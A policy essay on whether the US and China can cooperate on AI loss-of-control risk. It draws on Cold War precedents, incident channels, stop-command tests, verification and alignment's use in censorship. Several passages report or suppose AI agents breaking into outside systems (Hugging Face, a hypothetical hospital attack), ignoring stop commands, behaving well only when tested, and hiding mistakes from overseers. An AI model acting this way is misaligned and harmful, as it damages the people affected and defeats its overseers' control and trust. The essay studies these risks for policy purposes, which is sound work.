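A serious accident could show both governments that the danger is greater than they thought. Trump's change of tone is weak evidence of this. In September he wanted AI left alone, but in November he said it "may be too super" and announced the joint guardrails. By then he was facing a growing number of US technology outages and had replaced the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the outages changed his mind, or that AI caused them. He had also just returned from a summit that produced few concrete results and may have wanted something to announce.

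Leaders can also take an accident as a reason to go faster. Bessent described Chinese models as the source of "any SI-based attack" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But an American laboratory's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is hard to square with his account. Chinese officials could just as easily blame that break-in on American carelessness and conclude that it would be safer for China to lead.

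An accident that frightens only one government might not slow either of them. Suppose a failure inside a Chinese ministry convinces Beijing that the danger is severe, while Washington, which never hears of it, still thinks the danger is moderate. The United States races whatever China does. Beijing expects this, so it races too and loses 20 points instead of the 25 it would lose by slowing down alone. Both will slow down only if each believes the danger is severe and knows that the other believes it too.

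The openness that helps officials find faults at home would therefore help abroad too. Beijing could read about the Hugging Face break-in as easily as Washington could. If a Chinese ministry had an accident on that scale, disclosing it might do more to slow American laboratories than speeches about human control would, but Beijing would have to tell its main rival exactly how its systems had failed.

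## What do Cold War precedents show about cooperation between adversaries?

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. This meant giving their main rival embarrassing news about their own arsenals, much as Beijing or Washington might have to do after a serious AI accident. They agreed because silence seemed more dangerous, since a government that detected an unexplained nuclear explosion might take it for the start of an attack.

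Rival governments made several agreements with each other during the Cold War and just after it. Some lasted for decades, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the one on biological weapons almost from the start.

### Talking in a crisis

The crisis over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba badly frightened both governments in October 1962. The United States raised its strategic forces to one step below a general war posture. Neither leader wanted war, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* explains that accidents and miscalculations could still have caused one. Communication was also very slow, and one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in a form he could read.

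In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters because written messages seemed less likely to cause misunderstandings than a conversation through interpreters. The machines were commercially available and encrypted each message with a random key used only once, so neither side had to reveal its own secret codes. Leaders used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the planes leaving a nearby American carrier were going to investigate and were not joining the war.

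The 1971 agreement also required each side to announce missile tests aimed in the other's direction, and to send a warning if its radars detected something it could not identify. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental launch "as it deems necessary". There were no inspections. Each side could detect the other's unannounced missile tests by radar, but not an accident inside a depot, so compliance on accidents depended largely on good faith.

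At sea, American and Soviet captains risked starting a fight their governments had not ordered. Their ships followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A 1972 agreement required captains to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and stop practising attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other. Crews could see whether the other side complied, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep hidden. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

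The naval meetings continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, but exchanges about nuclear reactor safety stopped until the Reagan-Gorbachev summit of 1985, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. During that gap, Soviet engineers recorded the control-rod fault that later contributed to the Chernobyl explosion. Nobody knows whether they would have mentioned it to American colleagues, but they had less opportunity to. American politicians could cancel the reactor exchanges to punish Moscow with few immediate consequences for themselves, whereas cancelling the naval meetings would have put American sailors at risk.

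### The lock on the bomb

The United States also tried to get the Soviet Union to copy one of its safety devices, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The crew cannot arm the weapon until someone higher up sends the code. The first locks had three-digit combinations. Later ones used up to twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also buried the lock deep in the warhead so that trying to bypass it would ruin the weapon.

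The Americans first wanted these locks because of their allies. In 1960 a group inspecting NATO bases found a plane loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a June 1962 memorandum on permissive links for weapons in NATO and another, from August 1963, on the Minuteman, a missile based in the United States.

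American commanders resisted the locks at first. They later accepted them, partly because they could spread locked weapons out in a crisis without losing control over their use. Spreading the weapons out made them harder to destroy or capture.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. An unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help Moscow control its own officers. It kept the detailed designs secret. It asked for nothing in return, so it had no compliance to check. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks of its own, but the speech may have made little difference, because Moscow already stored many warheads away from the units that would fire them and had plenty of reasons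 to distrust its officers.

China also asked the United States for help with PALs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a request from 1982, when Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts made the request, and he passed it on to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Other accounts often describe a request in the early 1990s, which they say the Clinton administration refused because the details would reveal too much about American warheads.

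That objection looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts China as a nuclear power because China tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy laws would have been a better reason to refuse. Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos suspected that Russia had given China the help instead.

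The request came from weapons specialists, and it isn't clear whether the party's leaders wanted the locks, or why. They might have worried about thieves and accidents as much as disobedient officers. Still, the request is the closest nuclear parallel to an authoritarian government asking a rival for help in controlling its own AI.

The two cases also suggest that a simple safety device is easier to share than an advanced one. Soviet engineers who heard about a combination lock could design their own, but a lock built into the warhead is much harder to explain without revealing the warhead's design.

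### Treaties that restrained other countries

Rivals can also cooperate because they both want to stop someone else. This was part of the appeal of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963.

An earlier US-Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in September 1961, when Moscow resumed testing. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), published by the American research organisation CNA, says that doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and a desire to win over public opinion had all hindered the test-ban talks. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because a small one could look like an earthquake. By early 1963 Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Moscow, which suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

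The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided a dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both governments wanted to reduce radioactive fallout, and neither had to stop improving its weapons. The United States carried out more than half of its 1,054 nuclear tests after the treaty.

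The treaty would also have made it harder for new countries to develop a bomb if they had joined, but China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere fourteen months later.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had more success with other countries. The Soviet Union was particularly afraid of a West German bomb, and strongly opposed American plans for a nuclear-armed NATO force that might bring West Germany closer to one. According to CNA, Washington and Moscow worked out a bargain over nuclear sharing in NATO between 1964 and 1966 that cleared the way for the treaty. Washington dropped its plan for the joint force but kept its existing arrangements for basing American weapons in allied countries.

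Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check the nuclear facilities of members that do not have nuclear weapons. The treaty does not require the nuclear powers to accept the same inspections, so the United States and the Soviet Union got checks on countries they worried about without exposing their own secrets. Most countries joined and kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built them.

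### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union signed the convention and, within about two years, set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. Many of its tens of thousands of employees worked on weapons using diseases such as plague and smallpox. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, visited American sites in December 1991 expecting to find a secret programme, but found none. He defected the following year.

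Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme since April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat. Another defector did not confirm the wider programme until 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992.

The Sverdlovsk leak suggests that fear of losing control does not always make an authoritarian government careful. After seeing its own weapons kill Soviet citizens, the Soviet leadership hid the evidence and continued the programme for another decade. This may be partly because the leak killed people in Sverdlovsk but did not harm the leaders in Moscow.

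### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four countries, and the people guarding them often went unpaid. Americans and many Russian officials feared that someone would steal or sell a warhead, or the material to make one. The senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had persuaded Congress to pay for better security, and the resulting programme bought secure railway wagons, fences and alarms, and paid to dismantle missiles and submarines. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia.

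American auditors checked how recipients used the money and equipment, but Russia limited their access to its most sensitive sites, and the two sides argued about this for years. Scientists helped build trust. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, first visited Russia's two main weapons institutes in 1992, and his laboratory and two others then began working directly with them on security. He thinks basic research is always the best place to start because it lets people get to know each other before they have to discuss anything secret.

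Russia gave up little military strength, since it had already agreed to destroy many of the weapons, and it badly needed the money. As its finances improved and relations with Washington worsened, it had less reason to accept the auditors. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work in 2014. Russia in the 1990s was much more open than the Soviet Union, so the programme doesn't show that a secure authoritarian government would accept the same help.

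China is a better test of that, and the results are less encouraging. Hecker went there in 1994 partly because he feared that its nuclear materials were as badly protected as Russia's. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads depended on careful handling to be safe, because their designers had concentrated on reliability. An accident that set off the explosives at a single point might apparently have caused a nuclear explosion.

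Hecker's hosts were remarkably open, but he did not know that they had tested a bomb at Lop Nur during his visit. Chinese scientists told him they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. Some of the tests did serve that purpose. But according to a history he cites, the test that week demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later helped China put several on one missile.

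The Americans were also learning about Chinese weapons. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence, and their hosts knew this. Information visitors collected about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs, according to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats. In return, the Americans offered expertise in tracking nuclear material and verifying arms agreements. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a full system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

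The exchanges ended the next year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs, and newspapers reported that the source was Los Alamos. An expert panel agreed that spying had helped China, but advised the government not to abandon scientific contacts, which might be useful for safety and command. Hecker says Congress ignored this advice, though he is not a neutral witness because he ran Los Alamos and had promoted the exchanges.

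In 2004, China's weapons scientists wanted to resume cooperation with their American counterparts. The general in charge first asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials would agree that it had been legal but not that it had benefited the United States, and the letter never came. Some civilian work continued, including better protection for radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but direct cooperation between the weapons laboratories did not recover.

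### When cooperation worked

| Case | Did both sides believe in the danger? | Military cost | Means of checking | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and accident agreement | Yes | Almost none | Few, beyond radar | Both lasted |
| Incidents at sea | Yes | Small | Crews could see violations | Fewer dangerous encounters |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Moderate, with underground tests still legal | Detection from outside | Signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere |
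| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, about other countries | Small for the superpowers | Inspectors in other countries | Few new nuclear powers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Apparently not enough | Large, in Soviet eyes | None | Biopreparat |
| Nunn-Lugar | Yes | Small | Audits with limited access | About two decades of work |
| PALs for China | Probably | Possible loss of American secrets | No agreement to check | American refusal |

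The agreements that lasted dealt with dangers both sides believed in and required neither to give up much military advantage. Where they needed verification, it revealed few secrets. From the Soviet point of view, the Biological Weapons Convention did poorly on all three counts, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. An inspection system might have stopped Biopreparat, or it might have led the Soviet Union to refuse to sign.

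Previous contact between scientists seems to matter mainly when one side has to teach the other something. The hotline didn't depend on friendships between physicists, but securing Russian warheads did to some extent. In China, Agnew's personal contacts got him into Lop Nur, but they weren't enough to get Washington to release the locks. Contact can also make cooperation more vulnerable at home, since politicians who suspect a leak will look first at the people who have met with the other side.

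Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, especially since they include some of the best-known successes. The record may also make undemanding agreements look better than they were, because a promise such as answering a teleprinter is easy to keep.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

An agreement on AI would be harder to check than one on missiles. Missiles need silos, submarines or large vehicles, and the material for warheads comes from big industrial plants. A trained AI model is a set of files that its developer can copy. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop. AI is closer to biology in this respect, since a factory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or anthrax.

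Private companies also build most frontier AI. McNaughton could describe the American locks because the government owned them, but an AI company may treat its safety methods as trade secrets. A government also can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, so a promise of immediate notification like the one made in 1971 would not have helped Washington tell Beijing sooner. The speed of the AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 will be limited by how quickly companies report incidents.

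Sharing a safety method could also strengthen the rival. If a Chinese laboratory can't reliably stop its agents, it may let them do only 60 of every 100 tasks. If an American company then explains how to build a stop command that works, the laboratory can use agents for all 100. Its agents are then less likely to escape control, but it also has far more of them at work. Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, also made those weapons easier to use by letting commanders spread them out, so the difference between the two cases is one of degree.

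Sharing some safety knowledge would give away much less. An American laboratory could publish a test of whether an AI agent stops when told to without revealing how its own models work, just as McNaughton described a lock without handing over the design. Beijing could run the test in private, but Washington would then have to trust whatever Beijing chose to report. The results would also be worth little if a model detected the test and behaved well only during it.

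Unlike OpenAI's agents, a warhead does not look for ways around its safeguards. A lock that works today will probably work on the same warhead in ten years, while a method for controlling AI may fail on the next model. Rivals would therefore have to keep sharing what they learn, and regular contact between scientists would matter more than it did for the hotline.

American engineers might also object to how their help could be used. A lock on a nuclear missile helps a ruler control a few officers but doesn't help him police a city. A method that made AI agents obey reliably would work just as well on software that sends patrols to protesters' homes. An engineer who would gladly have given Beijing a better lock for its warheads might therefore refuse to share such a method.

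## Has a shared interest in control produced cooperation with China?

A shared interest in control has produced some cooperation between the United States and China, but nearly all of it requires little of either government. By late November 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to an American official, their leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in major military action. But neither government had published rules for the warnings, and the military understanding did not appear in any public document.

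### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries, which makes it firmer than most of what followed. Neither explained how the other could check that it was complying.

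The Geneva talks did not continue under Donald Trump. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases as areas where the two countries could work together. The White House's response was unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). In May 2026 the two governments set up a board to manage trade, but they seem to have left AI out of its work, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

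The US and China discussed AI again in September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the discussion, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges, held during trade consultations, candid and constructive. A few days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and approved the SI Dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*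 (2026).

Exchanging views commits neither side to anything. The incident channel could matter more, but it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

| Date | Agreement or event | Where the public can find it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Separate summaries | A second round |
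| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Both governments' summaries | A way to check |
| September 2026 | SI Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' statements | Definition of an incident, deadlines, contacts |
| 10 November 2026 | Plan to exchange testing practices | Bessent's speech | A list of what each side will share |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's television interview | A text, and a definition of "major" |
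| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next round | Press reports beforehand | Any known account of the meeting |

Fear of uncontrolled AI probably helped bring the two sides together. Before the summit, Bessent called runaway agents one of the main risks on which they hoped to reach a common understanding, according to Sing Tao. But both governments also wanted calmer relations, and AI talks gave them something to announce at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs.

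Because trade officials lead the dialogue, a trade dispute could interrupt it, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan interrupted American and Soviet exchanges on reactor safety. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the United States and China had extended their trade truce only two months past 10 November.

### What November added

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This went further than exchanging views, but it was an expectation, not an agreement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

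Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The evidence for an understanding on military AI is what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The two leaders did issue a written declaration with Vladimir Putin on the day they met, which said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

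Bessent's account is also ambiguous. In the sentence that The Straits Times quotes, he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks out one truck to destroy has made a military decision, but few officers would call it a major action. The first statement would forbid the drone to do this alone, but the second would probably allow it.

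It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. United Daily News reported beforehand that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as due that month. In an accompanying article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government is known to have published an account of the meeting, so there is no public evidence that it settled anything.

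China has also set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July, at the conference where Xi spoke about loss of control. Besides the training places mentioned earlier, Xi promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. These may be useful, but they won't help anyone stop an AI agent that disobeys instructions. The organisation is also an unlikely place for the United States and China to cooperate, because they disagree about global governance of AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump has said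 he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

### What could rivals safely share?

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

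Incident notices are probably the easiest thing to share. A notice that an agent has escaped is embarrassing, but a rival couldn't use it to build the agent. The main danger is that the notice may describe an unfixed software flaw, which the rival's hackers could use elsewhere. The sender could warn the affected organisation at once and withhold the details from everyone else until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

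Test methods are also fairly safe to share. For example, the two governments could agree on how to test whether an agent stops when told. A tester would give the agent 500 long tasks, send a stop command at a random moment in each, and count the cases in which it took another action. If it did so in ten, officials in both countries would know what the 2% failure rate meant. Each government could keep its own 500 tasks secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be much harder to share, because the examiners need the correct answers to mark it.

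Verification tools would let one side check a claim without seeing everything behind it. A sealed device in a data centre might record how much computing power a training run used, without copying the model. Each government would want its own engineers to help design the device, because it would worry that the other had hidden spying equipment inside. Distrust would therefore give both governments a reason to take part, which is unusual for joint projects.

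Neither side could safely hand over its best models, its training methods or its unpublished software flaws. Methods that make agents more reliable are a borderline case.

The dialogue may not even reach test methods. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

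### One notification, step by step

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent, and someone has left the test connected to the internet. The agent gets into an Ohio hospital's computers. The next day it deletes files the hospital needs to admit patients, so the hospital has to turn ambulances away.

The hospital will probably detect the problem first, but it will see only an attack through rented servers in a third country. The company may notice that its agent has been contacting outside computers but not know whose they are. Somebody has to connect the two observations, and the company is best placed to do so because it has the agent's records. If it doesn't read them for ten weeks, as happened at OpenAI, the channel between the governments won't help.

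The company must then tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but officials might still have to decide whether an accident in a test counts, and they might be afraid to report it to their superiors. In the United States, a state could act before the federal government does, as California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, for its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

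Next, Beijing must decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell Washington about. Triolo expects unauthorised access by an agent to be a likely trigger, which would call for a notice on Monday. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Beijing would not notify Washington until Tuesday.

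The threshold also determines how much work the channel creates. If agents from the two countries broke into each other's computers 300 times a year and caused serious harm in ten of those cases, Triolo's trigger would produce about six notices a week and Chan's fewer than one a month. Officials might start to ignore notices that arrived six times a week, but they would get little practice using the channel if notices came less than once a month. They could use both thresholds, with a weekly list for minor intrusions and an immediate call for anything that endangers lives.

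The notice should include when the agent entered, which systems it reached, which addresses it used, and whether it is still running. It should also list any passwords the agent took, so the hospital can change them. It does not need to include the model or how the company trained it.

Washington would then have to decide whether to believe the notice. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. But a spy who wants to stay inside the hospital's network would not hand over the addresses and passwords the hospital needs to lock him out. Beijing could also announce that the company will shut the agent down at noon, so that the hospital could check whether the intrusion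 stops then. These details would make the notice much more credible than an apology would, although an attacker who already had what he wanted could provide them too.

An official with some technical training could handle most of this. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an agent reached nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the message should quickly go to the leaders of both countries.

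The Chinese negotiating side seems to have had similar steps in mind. Yuyuan Tantian, citing a person involved, reported that the two governments needed to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what to share, and what should happen if someone fails to report. The last question is the hardest because neither government can fine the other. The commentary adds that without notices, officials will have no record of past cases from which to see how the risks are changing. This may be the best reason to start with a low threshold for reporting.

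### Is Beijing trying to slow America down?

Some Americans suspect that China wants AI talks mainly to hold back the leading country. According to CBS News, Trump said in September that China would like American progress to stop and that the United States would not slow down.

China may want cooperation in order to slow American AI companies, but nothing the two governments have agreed so far would delay them beyond the time needed to write a report. China's state media also attacked the most prominent American proposal for a slowdown, which suggests the government may not want one, although the proposal's tighter chip controls may explain the attack. Some Chinese experts are suspicious of American motives. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage. Both suspicions may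 be right, but a channel for communicating about AI incidents could still work.

The American suspicion becomes more serious if the talks move on to what developers must do before release, as Abiri proposes. Suppose American models are 26 weeks ahead of Chinese ones, and both countries agree to spend eight extra weeks testing each new generation. The American lead stays at 26 weeks if both comply, but if only the Americans do, it shrinks by eight weeks with each generation and is down to two weeks after three. So whether talks slow America down relative to China depends largely on whether China complies and whether Washington can tell.

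Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If so, a strong Chinese model could make the talks seem more urgent and make Trump less willing to hold them.

### The same words for different things

The two governments don't even fully agree on what to call the technology they are discussing. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Mint. This disagreement is harmless, but others may not be. The Diplomat noted in 2025 that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed that year because they disagreed about the terms.

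The two countries could easily disagree about what "control" means, since a Chinese official may take it to mean control by the party. Yuyuan Tantian's list of subjects for international discussion includes deepfakes that damage trust in society as well as models that escape. If an American chatbot told millions of Chinese users about the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Beijing might want to report it as a serious incident, while Washington would see a chatbot answering questions.

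The two sides can avoid much of this by agreeing on events instead of principles. An official doesn't need a theory of human control to tell whether an agent has entered a hospital's computers without permission. The two sides could also agree that the channel will not handle complaints about what a model has written. That would leave out some real dangers, such as a faked video of a general announcing a missile launch, but they could list such cases separately.

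The military understanding will be harder to repair this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on AI recommendations. The leaders' understanding would then be followed only formally. Liao also thinks governments lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. American and Chinese officers could write such scenarios together without revealing anything about their weapons.

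### Promises that nobody can check

Neither side can see inside the other's laboratories, so each could sign an agreement and ignore it. This is less of a problem for incident notices, because the victim is often in the other country. Suppose a government hides five incidents that affected its rival, and the rival has a 30% chance of tracing each one by itself. The rival then has about an 83% chance of tracing at least one. A government that expects to have to explain an incident later may prefer to report it early.

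This works only for accidents that cross the border. If an agent in a Chinese ministry starts hiding its mistakes from the minister, no one at an American hospital will notice. Such accidents may be the most informative for other developers, but a promise to report them would depend almost entirely on good faith.

Promises to test models can be partly verified. The US government could not watch Chinese developers test a model before release, but if they published the model's weights, American testers could run the stop test on it. A failure rate far above the one the developers had reported would suggest that their tests were poor or their report was false. American companies don't publish the weights of most of their best models, but Chinese testers could test the companies' public services if they had access.

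The military understanding would be the hardest to check. As with the drones in Ukraine, the wreckage doesn't show whether a person chose the target, and a colonel who approves every target leaves the same records as one who thinks carefully. The understanding may still be useful as a statement that both leaders find fully automatic war undesirable, but neither general staff should plan as if the other is complying.

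Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. That may be for the best for now, because a treaty that depended on secret inspections could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did. Better verification tools would make stronger promises possible later.

### A censor's toolkit

The engineer's objection is that a method for making AI obey would also serve the police. This objection would apply even if Beijing kept every promise. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship and manipulation. Alignment methods make a model follow somebody's intentions, whether or not those intentions are good.

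A developer can control a model at three stages. First, it can filter the data the model learns from. This requires a great deal of money and access to the whole training process, but it has the deepest effect, because the model can't easily repeat facts it never learned. The developer can then train the model to prefer some answers and refuse others, which costs less and lasts, although determined users can often get around it. Finally, it can control the running model with hidden instructions or a filter on the answers, which is cheap and quick but has a shallow effect.

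Ball and Hackemann give Chinese examples of all three. Companies remove "problematic" material from their training data. They also reportedly prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. That is at least ten times the minimum in the 2024 technical document. In an example of answer filtering, Financial Times reporters watched a Chinese model write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal.

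Chinese censorship can affect models built in other countries without anyone intending it. Western models sometimes give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because they were trained on Chinese text that censors had already filtered.

These examples show that China uses alignment methods for censorship, but not that foreign research made its censorship much better. Chinese engineers can build a filter themselves, and a government can simply ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users, and the danger grows as AI acts with less supervision. They would rather have independent audits, more competition between models, and standard tests that reveal what a model suppresses. Foreigners could run such tests on Chinese models without the developer's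 cooperation, but a censor could also use them to find out what his model still reveals.

Ball and Hackemann are mainly concerned with information. A method for keeping AI under control could matter more to a regime that wants AI to police people. The ruler in the earlier example kept a human veto when the chance of losing control of his AI was 5%, and automated fully when it was 1%. If an American laboratory gave him a method that cut the risk from 5% to 1%, he would no longer have a reason to keep the officers who could refuse his orders. His subjects would then lose the small protection that his fear of losing control had given them.

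A test has a different effect because it measures the risk without reducing it. If the same ruler believed his risk was 1% and a test showed it was 5%, he would bring the officers back. This suggests that sharing ways to find faults is safer than sharing ways to fix them.

| What an American laboratory or government might share | Use in keeping AI under control | Use in repression |
|---|---|---|
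| Incident notices | Warn others of a failure | Almost none |
| Verification tools | Let rivals check promises | Little, if they measure training and not users |
| Tests of whether agents stop | Find a fault | Some, if a good result persuades officials to automate |
| Training that makes agents obey | Fixes the fault | High, since it replaces people who might refuse |
| Stronger refusals and answer filters | Stop dangerous instructions | High, since they also stop banned opinions |

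The last row includes some of the safety work that Western governments most want from Chinese companies. A defence that stops users from tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb will also stop them from tricking it into discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Ball and Hackemann describe the view, which they don't share, that such tricks help protect freedom. One compromise would be to share methods that work only for a narrow subject, such as a filter trained to recognise instructions for making pathogens. To build a similar filter for banned opinions, censors would need their own examples of those opinions, which Chinese censors already have.

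The engineer from the earlier example could therefore publish the stop test and keep the training method to herself. Chinese engineers might still use her test to find the fault and repair it themselves, and the police might adopt the agent a year or two later than if she had published both. But if she published nothing, a company in Hangzhou might not learn that its agent ignored stop commands until the agent was already in use at the hospital in Ohio.
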